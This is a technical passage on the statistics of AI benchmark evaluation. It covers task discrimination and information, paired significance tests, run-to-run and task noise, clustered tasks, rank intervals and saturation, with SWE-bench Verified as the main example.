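The two-parameter model assumes that a single ability explains how a system performs on every task. Researchers can relax this assumption by giving each system several abilities. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) explains that one ability can then sometimes make up for another, as when someone recognises a person by voice because the picture is blurred. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* looked for separate abilities in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and interpreted the four main ones as quantitative modelling, recall, conceptual explanation and applied judgement. Sorting questions by school subject would not have separated these abilities, because they span subjects. GPT-5 drafted the labels, and the paper treats them as descriptive, not definitive.

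The model treats a task's difficulty as the same for every system. AIMS's *Data*, a textbook chapter from a Stanford University group that studies AI measurement, warns that the difficulty of an interactive task can depend on what the system has already done. For instance, a system that damages its environment early on faces a harder task than systems that don't.

The model also assumes that tasks are independent once ability is taken into account. Tasks from the same repository can violate this. SWE-bench's tasks come from only 12 projects, and a system that cannot get one project's tests to run may fail many of its tasks for that reason. If every system either passes all ten tasks in a group or fails all ten, the group provides only as much information as one task. An evaluator who counts them as ten independent tasks will report a standard error about three times too small. The estimates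 of the tasks' discrimination can also be too high, because their results agree perfectly and may dominate the ability estimates.

Finally, estimating discrimination requires many different systems. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found in simulations that adding questions improved the estimates of ability but did little for those of difficulty and discrimination, which improved with more models. A suite run on only seven systems will therefore have poor estimates of discrimination, however many tasks it contains.

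Repeated runs can partly make up for having few systems. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, using pass rates instead of single pass/fail results reduced the number of systems required by a factor of 30 to 60. But they assumed that the pass rates were accurate to within about one percentage point, which would take about 2,500 runs for a task that a system solves half the time. With five runs, as in ExpertCrowd-SWE, the typical error for such a task is about 22 points, so the reduction would probably be much smaller.

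Systems that share a base model provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated systems. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used 1,000 models from a public leaderboard, but only 869 were distinct, and they represented 50 combinations of model family and size. Difficulty estimates from two random halves of the models had a correlation of 0.992. Related models would have fallen into both halves, however, so this does not show that the estimates would hold for a new family. The same concern applies to coding results when many systems are scaffolds around the same few models. If one model is good at using a certain library, five scaffolds built on it may all solve a task that stronger systems fail.

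### How much discrimination varies in practice

*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimated discrimination for 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks, including two coding suites, HumanEval and MBPP, another collection of short Python problems. It fitted the four-parameter model to results from 12 language models, including four weak ones added to widen the range of ability. Discrimination varied considerably, but the benchmarks with the highest average discrimination were often not the most informative. The table shows how four of the benchmarks rank among the 11, with 1 as the highest.

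| Benchmark | Difficulty | Discrimination | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| HumanEval | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| MBPP | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 3 | 11 | 1 |

A likely reason is that most of the questions were too easy for the best models. Few questions had a difficulty above 1, while the best models had abilities above 3. When a system's ability is two units above a task's difficulty, the information is 0.105 if a = 1 but only 0.042 if a = 2.5, because the steeper curve has already flattened out near 100%. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) likewise finds that discrimination adds the most information when a question's difficulty is close to the model's ability.

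Zhou and colleagues then ranked the stronger models using different selections of 1,000 questions. They compared each ranking with one from two public leaderboards that collect human preferences, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Agreement was 0.24 using all the questions, 0.38 using the 1,000 with the highest discrimination, and 0.90 using the 1,000 with the most information. The questions with the highest discrimination separated strong models from weak ones, but the strong models scored almost the same on them.

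Some of the variation in these estimates is probably noise, because Zhou and colleagues estimated four numbers for each question from the results of at most 12 models. When they re-estimated discrimination using random subsets of the questions, the new estimates had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 with the originals. This shows that the estimates are somewhat stable when the questions change, but not whether they are stable when the models change. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested four fitting methods, including a neural network of the same general kind, in 18,000 simulated conditions. It found that methods able to handle large benchmarks can give unreliable results for individual questions when there are few models.

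Larger samples also show that tasks vary in how well they separate stronger models from weaker ones. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* analyzed 72 models' results on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions and found that some questions had poor discrimination, even though experts had reviewed them. In a check with 122 models, the estimates stayed fairly stable when the researchers left out each developer's models in turn.

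The evidence for current coding suites is less direct. AIMS's *SWE-bench Verified* page analyzes 134 systems on 500 tasks, and its *DeepSWE* page analyzes 68 systems on 113 tasks. Both analyses use a one-parameter model, which assumes that every task has the same discrimination, so they cannot show how much discrimination varies. They do show how well a model with that assumption predicts results. AIMS fitted each model to 80% of the results and predicted the rest with an AUC of 0.941 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.845 for DeepSWE.

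The first figure suggests that differences in discrimination matter little for predicting results on SWE-bench Verified, at least across such a wide range of systems. They could still matter when comparing two systems of similar ability. The lower figure for DeepSWE could reflect varying discrimination, but it could also arise because the tasks test several skills or because results vary randomly between runs. DeepSWE has nearly five results for each pair of system and task, and no model can predict which of several identical runs will succeed. Testing whether a two-parameter model fitted to the same data predicts held-out results better would help show whether discrimination matters.

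### The risk of narrowing the suite

Selecting tasks for high discrimination can narrow what a suite measures. In a suite of 80 bug repairs and 20 optimisation tasks, for example, the repairs would dominate the total score, so measured "ability" would be mostly skill at repairs. The optimisation tasks may have low discrimination for that reason alone, and an evaluator who deleted the 20 least discriminating tasks could remove every optimisation task. Results on the remaining tasks would correlate more strongly with one another, but the suite would no longer test optimisation.

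Fitting the two-parameter model has a milder version of this effect even if the evaluator keeps every task. The model weights each success by the task's discrimination when estimating ability, so solving one task with a = 2 counts as much as solving four with a = 0.5. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluation, points out that two AI systems with the same accuracy can therefore receive different ability estimates. The weights also affect which skills count most.

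Choosing the most informative tasks has a similar problem. Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*, tried to predict systems' scores on four SWE-bench suites from their results on 10% of the tasks. Choosing only the most informative tasks tended to produce a set that was too hard and repetitive, and the predicted scores were off by 17.6 percentage points on average. When they grouped the tasks by pass rate first and chose the most informative in each group, the error fell to 4.1 points. Agreement on the ranking of systems improved much less, from 0.825 to 0.888 on the scale Zhou and colleagues used. A narrow selection may therefore be acceptable to someone who only wants to know which system would rank higher on the full suite.

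Grouping tasks by pass rate ensures a range of difficulty, but not a range of skills. To protect the optimisation tasks, a designer can decide in advance how many tasks each skill should have, and compare discrimination only among tasks that test the same skill. Reporting a separate score for each skill would also reveal a system that is good at repairs and poor at optimisation, but these scores would be less precise. If all tasks are equally informative, an ability estimate from 20 optimisation tasks has twice the standard error of one from 80 repairs.

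## How small a gap a whole suite can detect

Adding tasks to a suite makes its scores more precise, but the number of tasks needed to tell two systems apart depends on how often their results differ. In the toy suite of 100 tasks from the first section, system A solved 60 tasks and system B solved 54, including nine that only A solved and three that only B solved.

### The paired comparison

Both systems attempted the same tasks, so an evaluator can compare them task by task, not just by their totals. The standard method for pass/fail results is the exact McNemar test, which uses only the discordant tasks, those that one system passed and the other failed. If A and B are equally strong, each discordant task is equally likely to favour either one. The p-value is the chance, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

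Twelve coin tosses have 2¹² = 4,096 equally likely outcomes. A wins at least nine tosses in 299 of them, and B does in another 299, so p = 598/4,096 = 0.146. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant if p is below 0.05. A's six-point lead is therefore not enough to establish that A is stronger. A split of 10 to 2 would have been statistically significant (p = 0.039).

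A and B agree by construction on the 70 tasks in the easy and unsolved bands. If the evaluator drops those tasks, A scores 20 out of 30 and B scores 14 out of 30, so the gap widens from six points to 20. The split is still nine to three and p is still 0.146, so the comparison is no more precise, even though the new gap looks far more convincing. Dropping the tasks does make the next test cheaper to run.

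Pairing makes the estimate of the gap more precise. If A and B had each attempted a different set of 100 tasks, the standard error of the gap would be 7.0 points, because one set might happen to be easier. On shared tasks it is 3.4 points. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared small language models on question-answering and mathematics tests. Across 40 comparisons, a formula for unpaired scores typically required 2.15 times as many questions as one for paired scores.

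### Choice of tasks and run-to-run variation

A lead can be due to luck in two ways. The suite may happen to contain tasks that suit one system, and a system may happen to succeed on runs that it would usually fail. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought standard methods for measuring such noise to language model testing, and Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the two kinds separately. If each system makes r runs on each of n tasks, the variance of the gap between their scores is

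variance = (T + R/r) / n

and the standard error is its square root. T is the task noise, which measures how much the true gap between the systems varies from task to task. If A's chance of success were exactly five points higher than B's on every task, T would be zero and any selection of tasks would do. R is the run noise. For each task it is pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB), where pA and pB are the systems' chances of solving it, averaged over the suite. If both systems always solved or always failed each task, R would be zero and repeated runs would add nothing.

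Suppose that T = 0.03 and R = 0.09, which add up to 0.12, about the total in the toy suite. The last column of the table shows the true gap that would turn out significant in 80% of repetitions of the test (80% power). This gap is 2.8 times the standard error.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error of the gap | Gap detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1.55 points | 4.3 points |
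| 500 | 4 | 1.02 points | 2.9 points |
| 500 | Unlimited | 0.77 points | 2.2 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.77 points | 2.2 points |

In this example, unlimited runs on 500 tasks are no more precise than one run on each of 2,000 tasks. An evaluator who can do 2,000 runs of each system should prefer new tasks to repeats, because new tasks reduce both kinds of noise. But someone has to write and check each new task, while a repeat takes only computing time. Repeats are a good choice while R/r is larger than T. Here R/r equals T at three runs, and with more runs, most of the remaining noise comes from the tasks.

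Run noise is large in practice. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models with two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, ten times for each configuration, for 60,000 task attempts in all. Within each set of ten, the highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores still varied when the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, was set to zero. In two temperature-zero attempts at a Django task, a model wrote the same first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then phrased its next step slightly differently. In one attempt it searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

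Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of each system, and detecting a one-point improvement takes about 36. These figures account only for run noise, so they apply only to comparisons on those 500 tasks. Comparing how well the systems repair software in general also requires allowing for task noise, which more runs can't remove.

Wang found that run noise is usually larger than task noise when the models are similar. For two versions of a model trained from the same starting point, the standard error from the choice of SWE-bench Verified tasks was about a sixth of the standard error from run-to-run variation. Averaging results over five training checkpoints raised the gap between the two versions from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. The strengths of two systems from different companies may differ more, in which case task noise is larger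 and repeated runs help less.

At the extreme, a suite could be a single task run many times. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had six systems improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each system 52 times. The variation between identical runs was typically larger than the whole spread between the six systems' averages. Comparisons based on three runs per system put the weaker system ahead 28% to 44% of the time, and the researchers estimate that a reliable comparison would take 39 to 113 runs per system. The resulting ranking would still hold only for that task.

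### Multiple comparisons and clustered tasks

When an evaluator compares many pairs of systems, some differences will look significant by chance. An evaluator who tests 29 pairs of equally strong systems at the 0.05 level should expect one or two false positives. Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on, and stops at the first result that is no longer significant. The correction also makes real differences harder to detect. According to Kotawala, correcting for all 45 pairs among ten systems can require up to 2.14 times as many tasks.

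Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) report in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that their test on SWE-bench Verified, which corrects for multiple comparisons, detects a gap of about 6.3 points with 80% power. This matches the example above, where 4.3 points times the square root of 2.14 is also about 6.3. An evaluator who planned only one comparison, and chose the pair before seeing any results, could use 4.3 points instead.

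The calculations so far also treat tasks as independent, although tasks from the same repository may not be. In SWE-bench Verified, 231 of the 500 tasks come from Django, according to a breakdown in *Pairing Matters* (2026). Statisticians adjust for such clusters by dividing the number of tasks by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (average cluster size − 1) × correlation

The correlation measures how similar the gap between the two systems is across tasks in the same cluster. With 12 equal clusters and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is about 3, so 500 tasks give about as much information as 165 independent ones.

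Adjusting for clusters can overturn a result. Kotawala examined nine pairs of neighbouring models on MMLU-Pro, using its 14 subjects as clusters. One pair appeared to need 432 questions to separate with 80% power, but needed 13,621 after the adjustment, more than the test contains. The test was too small to separate four of the pairs before the adjustment and six after it. Other ways of grouping the questions gave between five and nine, so this count depends heavily on how clusters are defined.

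*Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) compares two versions of a scaffold around the same model. On SWE-bench Verified, one version solved 17.2 percentage points more of the tasks. It did better in six of the 11 repositories and tied in the other five. A test that counts each repository once gives p = 0.0625 after Holm's correction, so even this large gap is not significant. On SWE-Bench Pro the gap was smaller, at 13.0 points, but the same version did better in all 11 repositories, and p was 0.006. The test is strict because it ignores the size of each difference, but it suits a claim that the advantage would carry over to new projects.

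Repeated runs on one task also form a cluster. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026) compares two systems over 180 pairs of runs on 60 tasks. In 21 pairs one system succeeded and the other failed, and in 15 the reverse happened. Treating the pairs as independent would give a p-value of about 0.40. The paper's test treats the 60 tasks as the units and gives 0.52.

### The leaders of SWE-bench Verified

In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026; not the team behind BRIDGE) applied the paired comparison to 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified. They downloaded the results in July 2026, but the submissions date from 2023 to 2025. The findings therefore describe the leading public entries of 2025 and don't show how well the suite separates newer systems.

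Across all 134 submissions, 468 of the 500 tasks are informative. The number falls as the comparison narrows to the leaders.

| Highest-scoring submissions compared | All solve | None solve | Informative tasks | Reliability (KR-20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 146 | 35 | 319 | 0.940 |
| 20 | 250 | 41 | 209 | 0.722 |
| 10 | 285 | 51 | 164 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 378 | 86 | 36 | not calculated |

The top two submissions each solve 396 tasks, including 18 that the other fails, so the suite gives no reason to prefer either.

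KR-20 measures how consistently the tasks rank the systems. It is close to 1 when systems that succeed on one task tend to succeed on the others, and close to 0 when success on one task barely predicts success on the rest. For all 134 submissions it is 0.994. By a common convention, a test should reach about 0.90 before anyone uses it to make decisions about individuals, and KR-20 for the top ten alone is far below that. It is lower because the ten systems are so close in ability that chance and individual strengths account for more of the differences between their scores, not because the tasks are worse for this group.

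Liu and colleagues ran the exact McNemar test on each pair of neighbours among the top thirty systems, and none of the 29 pairs differed significantly. The smallest p-value was 0.545, so the result doesn't depend on any correction for multiple comparisons. Neighbours' total scores typically differed by one task, but there were 61 tasks that one system passed and the other failed. With that many, one system would need to lead by 17 tasks, or 3.4 points, for the difference to be significant.

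Some of this disagreement is probably luck, since each submission has only one run per task. In one of the configurations that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, repeated scores had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, which implies that two runs of the same system would differ on roughly 60 of the 500 tasks. That system scored 63.5%, below the leaders, so the comparison is only approximate, but it suggests that neighbours on the leaderboard may differ little more than two runs of the same system do.

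The same test found significant differences in 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs on SWE-bench's full Test split, which has 2,294 tasks. The 24 submissions there ranged from 0.2% to 52.6%, so the gaps between neighbours were wider, with a median of 42 tasks. The size of the split also made differences easier to detect. A gap of 42 tasks is 1.8 points on this split. The same 1.8 points would be only nine tasks out of 500, too few to be significant among 61 discordant tasks.

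Liu and colleagues explain the ties at the top partly by nesting, the share of the weaker system's solved tasks that the stronger system also solves. Median nesting among the 16 submissions that solve at least 370 tasks is 0.935. It would be 0.774 if the systems had the same scores but solved tasks at random. The leaders therefore solve largely the same tasks.

The systems are hard to separate because nesting is incomplete and the leads are tiny. If the stronger system solved everything that the weaker one solved, no discordant tasks would favour the weaker system, and a lead of only six tasks would be significant (p = 0.031). At a nesting of 0.935, however, a weaker system that solves 380 tasks solves about 25 that the stronger one fails, far more than the one or two tasks that separate their totals.

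The tasks that no longer separate the top ten submissions have an average discrimination of 2.52, compared with 1.82 for the 164 that still do. These estimates come from a two-parameter model fitted to all the submissions, including weak ones from 2023. As in the study by Zhou and colleagues, the tasks that best separate strong systems from weak ones do little to rank the strong ones. The whole suite provides 2.3 times as much information about a middling submission as about one in the top ten.

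Even a clear lead on this leaderboard would not necessarily be due to the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears with nine scaffolds, and its scores range from 168 to 317 tasks solved, a spread of 29.8 percentage points. The whole top thirty spans 8.8 points. Among models with at least two scaffolds, the median range is 15.6 points. Scaffolds can also rank differently with different models, and two of them swap order between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The teams chose their own models and scaffolds and put in different amounts of work, so these ranges do not measure the effect of the scaffold alone. Repeat submissions of the same scaffold and model on different dates differed by a median of 5.4 points.

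Dong and colleagues reached a similar result with the September 2026 leaderboard. On both SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0, none of the 45 pairs in the top ten differed significantly. They also checked how errors in the tests affect the ranking. Stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the solutions that the median system had passed. This share varied by about two points between systems, while neighbours on the leaderboard were typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. Correcting for these rejections reversed eight of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had not been tied. Removing the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so the original order of neighbours carried little information.

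### How many extra tasks would separate two systems

The McNemar test also gives a rule for how much larger a suite would have to be. Let b be the number of tasks that only the first system solves and c the number that only the second solves. When b + c is fairly large, the difference is significant if

|b − c| ≥ 1.96 × √(b + c)

Suppose that the evaluator makes the suite k times as large with tasks of the same kind, so that b and c both grow k times. The left side then grows k times, but the right side grows only by the square root of k. Solving for k gives

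k = 1.96² × (b + c) / (b − c)²

For the toy suite, this is 3.84 × 12/36, or 1.28, so the suite would need about 128 tasks instead of 100. The rule is slightly optimistic for such small numbers. By the exact test, a three-to-one split first becomes significant at 15 to 5, which would take about 167 tasks. Also, even if A's true advantage is as large as it appears, a suite of 128 tasks has only about an even chance of producing a significant result. By Kotawala's formula, raising that chance to 80% would take about 254 tasks.

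Liu and colleagues applied the rule to neighbouring pairs of leading systems on SWE-bench Verified. They left out two pairs with tied scores, for which no number of similar tasks would be enough. The upper median (the higher of the two middle values) was 52 times the suite's current size, or about 26,000 tasks. That figure comes from a pair with 54 discordant tasks, split 28 to 26. A lead of two tasks is so uncertain that the true gap could be several times larger or could favour the other system, so 26,000 indicates the scale of the problem and is not a realistic target.

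The gap between the systems affects k much more than the number of discordant tasks does, because the rule squares the gap. If the 54 discordant tasks had split about 32 to 22, roughly 900 tasks would be enough. Liu and colleagues therefore advise designers to look for new kinds of task on which the leaders differ consistently, instead of adding more tasks of the same kind. Designers cannot keep only the tasks that one of the two systems wins, since that would decide the comparison in advance.

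### Ranks, tiers and rank intervals

A ranked list gives every system its own place even when the evidence doesn't support the order. One remedy is to publish a measure of precision with each gap. Kotawala proposes the resolution ratio, which is the number of tasks in the suite divided by the number needed to detect the observed gap with 80% power. For the toy suite, it is 100/254, or about 0.4. In the 40 comparisons between small models, every gap of up to two points had a ratio below 1, and every gap of more than five points had a ratio above 1. Requiring a ratio of at least 1 is stricter than requiring p < 0.05, because a result that is only just significant has a ratio of about 0.5.

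Submissions can also be grouped into tiers. Liu and colleagues start with the highest-scoring submission and add the next ones down until one differs significantly from the leader, which then begins a new tier. This divides the top thirty into tiers of 8, 12 and 10, or into only two tiers, of 19 and 11, with Holm's correction. The boundaries can be misleading because the systems on either side of one may not differ significantly from each other. The first tier ends at 382 solved tasks and the second begins at 378. The system with 378 differs significantly from the leader, but there is no evidence that it differs from the one with 382.

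Rank intervals avoid sharp boundaries by giving each system a range of plausible ranks. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) builds them from paired tests, applying Holm's correction across each system's comparisons with the others. If four of ten systems are significantly worse than system A and none is significantly better, A's rank interval is 1 to 6. The method can also predict a system's rank on a new dataset from its rank intervals on earlier ones. A coding evaluator could treat each repository as a dataset and estimate how a system would rank on an unfamiliar project.

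In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) ranked 173 SWE-bench Verified entries on each of 5,000 random samples of the suite's tasks, a method called bootstrapping. The two tied leaders each came first in only about 30% of the samples, and the 80% interval for both was ranks 1 to 6. Tiers based on these intervals put 13 systems in the leading group, or 24 with 95% intervals.

The two methods can disagree when systems are equally strong. In simulations with ties, intervals from an ordinary bootstrap contained the true rank only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for Neuhof and Benjamini's. Xu and colleagues draw fewer tasks than the suite contains, 268 of 500 each time. In theory this solves the problem for very large suites, but it is less clear how well the theory applies at that size.

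An interval that is right 95% of the time for a system chosen in advance may be right less often for whichever system ranks first. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) explains that anyone who chooses a system after seeing the ranking needs intervals with a 95% chance of all being correct, and these are usually wider. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) adds that ordinary intervals are valid for a single look at the results, but people check leaderboards repeatedly and may stop testing once the order seems clear. Its intervals remain valid however often people look.

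The winner's score is also too high on average, because the system that comes first is more likely than others to have been lucky. Xu and colleagues estimate that this inflates the leading score on SWE-bench Verified by 0.9 points. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. A suite would need about four times as many tasks to halve the inflation.

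None of these methods can show that two systems are equally good. A non-significant result may mean only that the suite is too small. In the toy suite, the 95% confidence interval for A's lead runs from −0.7 to 12.7 points, so the results are consistent with both equal ability and a 12-point lead. To support a claim of equality, an evaluator must decide in advance how small a difference would not matter, then show that the whole interval lies within that margin. For two SWE-bench Verified leaders that disagree on 61 tasks and differ by one task in total score, the interval runs from about −2.9 to 3.3 points. An evaluator could treat them as equal if differences of up to four points don't matter, but not if a two-point difference would change the choice between them.

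## Saturation, and the use of tasks that nearly every system solves

A suite is saturated for a group of systems when they all score close to the highest attainable score and its results cannot reliably separate them. Evaluators then need harder tasks to tell those systems apart. The leading submissions to SWE-bench Verified are statistically tied, but a tie alone does not make a suite saturated. If the tied systems score far below the maximum, the same suite may still separate next year's systems.

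### What counts as saturation

A suite on which every system scores highly may not be saturated. Suppose system C solves 970 of 1,000 tasks and system D solves 990, with 25 tasks that only D solves and five that only C solves. The exact McNemar test gives p = 0.0003, so the suite still separates them clearly.

Saturation can look like a slowdown in progress. Suppose every task in a suite has a difficulty of 0 in the one-parameter model, and the best system starts with an ability of 0 and gains one unit a year. Its yearly scores will be 50%, 73%, 88%, 95%, 98% and 99%. The yearly gain shrinks from 23 points to one even though ability rises at a constant rate. The leading systems can also stay at similar scores far below the maximum. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls this stagnation.

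A test suite will saturate once systems are good enough to solve nearly all of its tasks. It can saturate sooner if systems saw the tasks or their solutions in training, because this contamination can raise their scores. To check for contamination, an evaluator can write new tasks of the same kind and difficulty. If the top-scoring systems do much worse on these, contamination probably raised their original scores.

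Broken tasks lower the highest achievable score, so a suite can be saturated well below 100%. The top submissions to SWE-bench Verified tie at about 80%, but it is hard to say whether the suite is saturated, because that depends on how many of the remaining tasks are broken.

A suite can be saturated for the strongest systems and still be useful for weaker ones. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports results on 159 coding tasks, sampled from those that the three strongest models of the previous half-year had all solved. Those three models score 100% by construction, so the set is saturated for them. But only 52 of the tasks were solved by every model in the comparison. Some of the failures on the other 107 may be bad luck, because each model's result came from a single attempt. Even so, describing a suite as "saturated" is incomplete without naming the systems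 it is saturated for.

### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues looked for saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks, including HumanEval, SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. For each benchmark, they took the scores of the five best models and compared the gap between first and fifth place with its standard error:

R = (first score − fifth score) / standard error

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 if the two scores are identical and approaches 0 as the gap grows. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the team classes as high. Fourteen of those had an index of at least 0.9, which the team classes as very high.

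The index measures only how close together the scores are, so a high value can mean either that systems have nearly solved the test or that they have stopped improving well below a perfect score. LiveBench, a regularly updated set of questions, has an index of 0.99 although the best models score only about 79% on it.

The number of saturated benchmarks also depends on how the standard error is defined. The benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, so Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions in the formula with its square root to stop the largest benchmarks from dominating. Math-500, which has 500 mathematics problems, therefore counts as having only about 22, and its standard error is almost five times as large. The last column of this table shows what the index would be with the full number of questions.

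| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | Published index | Index if every question counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | below 0.001 |

When the team made this change for all 60 benchmarks, the order stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five. The finding that nearly half are saturated therefore depends heavily on the formula. Comparisons between types of benchmark should be more reliable, since they depend mostly on the order.

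Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated (54.5% of those more than five years old, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old). This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but when the team analysed all the features together, age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, partly because of the formula. More questions reduce the standard error, which lowers the index even if the gap stays the same.

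Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a substantial benefit. Benchmarks with free-form answers were about as saturated as those with a fixed choice of answers, and avoiding templates when writing questions did not clearly help either. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average, which explains most of the difference. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. This suggests that having experts write the tasks in a coding suite may delay saturation more than changing the format would.

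### What easy tasks are good for

Evaluators could save money by deleting the tasks that all the leading systems solve, but keeping some helps reveal faults in the scaffold or environment. Suppose a system normally solves each of 40 easy tasks 99% of the time. It would fail three or more in fewer than 1% of evaluations. If a fault then makes one task attempt in ten crash, the chance of at least three failures rises to 83%, so the evaluator will probably notice.

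The same fault is much harder to notice on middle tasks. If the system normally solves half of 40 such tasks, the fault lowers the expected number solved from 20 to 18, which is well within normal variation. An evaluator who investigated a middle-task score only when it was as unlikely as three failures on the easy tasks would catch the fault about 4% of the time.

This check doesn't require many different tasks. Ten easy tasks with four runs each would detect random crashes about as well as 40 tasks with one run each. Running the reference solutions takes less compute and checks the tests and environment, but it does not check the scaffold. Neither check will find a fault that affects only long tasks, such as a time limit that is too short.

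Easy tasks can also catch regressions, where an update breaks something that used to work. Suppose an update to a scaffold makes its editing tool drop backslashes. The simplest fix for django-11099 replaces `$` with `\Z`, so the tool would write a plain `Z` and Django would reject ordinary usernames. If a system still had its earlier 99% solve rate on this task, it would fail three times in a row by chance only one time in a million. The missing backslash might also make a system fail a difficult task, but the evaluator would have little reason to suspect the scaffold.

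Measuring weaker systems, such as small, cheap models or models from earlier years, also requires easy tasks. These systems almost always fail harder tasks, so those tasks provide little information about their ability, and a system that fails every task has no finite ability estimate. Easy tasks also help put old and new systems on one scale, because they may be the only tasks the old systems solve.

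### Measuring reliability

A system that succeeds 99% of the time has about a 61% chance of completing 50 routine repairs without a failure. At 97%, the chance is only 22%. The difference matters to someone who wants to leave a system unsupervised, but it takes many runs to measure. For 80% power (a gap of 2.8 standard errors), the number of runs that each system needs is

n = 2.8² × (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.97 × 0.03) / 0.02² ≈ 765

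This approximation slightly underestimates the number of runs needed because failures are so rare, and an exact test needs about 100 more runs. With 40 easy tasks, 765 runs is about 19 per task.

Checking one system against a fixed standard takes fewer runs. Suppose an evaluator runs the system 303 times and accepts it if it fails no more than four times. A system with a true success rate of 97% would pass 5% of the time, and one with a 99% rate would pass 81% of the time.

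Middle tasks can detect the same difference in ability with far fewer runs. In the one-parameter model, a gain in ability that raises the success rate on an easy task from 97% to 99% raises the success rate on a middle task from 50% to about 75%, which takes only about 53 runs per system to detect. But results on middle tasks can predict reliability on easy tasks only if the model holds at the extremes, where it assumes that a system whose ability is far above a task's difficulty will almost never fail. A strong system may still fail occasionally on easy tasks, and an evaluator has to run those tasks to find out how often.

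A test from outside coding shows that a near-perfect average can hide inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for most people, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, a stricter score gives models four tries at each variant and credits a family only if all 16 answers are right. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this score, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

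The failures were unevenly spread over the questions. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% correctly on a single try. If every answer had the same independent 2.2% chance of being wrong, it would get all 16 answers right for about 70% of the families. It did so for 92.4%, so its errors were concentrated in a small share of the families. An evaluator can use repeated runs to identify those families, but can't identify them from a single average.

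The stricter consistency score also spreads out the leading models, which lie within about 12 points of one another on it, compared with about two points on single-try scores. But with only 136 families, a score of around 86% has a standard error of about three points, so many models with neighbouring scores would still be hard to separate. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the benchmark's confidence intervals account for similarity between variants by resampling whole families.

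These numbers may not carry over to coding, because errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers and coding tasks are mostly text. Kelly and colleagues also built each family around a question that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries, so models probably fail these questions more often than other easy ones. Faisal reports that human raters also made mistakes, averaging 90.8% on a single attempt.

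A coding evaluator can measure consistency with pass^k, the chance that all of k runs succeed. If a system succeeds in c of n runs on a task, the estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If a system succeeds in nine of ten runs on a task, its pass@1 is 0.90. Its pass@4 is 1, because any four of the runs include at least one success, but its pass^4 is 126/210, or 0.60. If every task in a suite gave these results, the suite would look saturated on pass@4 but leave plenty of room for improvement on pass^4.

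### What easy tasks cost

Easy tasks can use up much of an evaluation budget. The ten highest-scoring public submissions to SWE-bench Verified all solve the same 285 of its 500 tasks. At $350 to $500 for a full test of one system, those tasks would cost $200 to $285 if all tasks cost the same, though easy tasks probably require less computing. The 765 runs for a reliability comparison would cost roughly $540 to $770 per system at the same rate.

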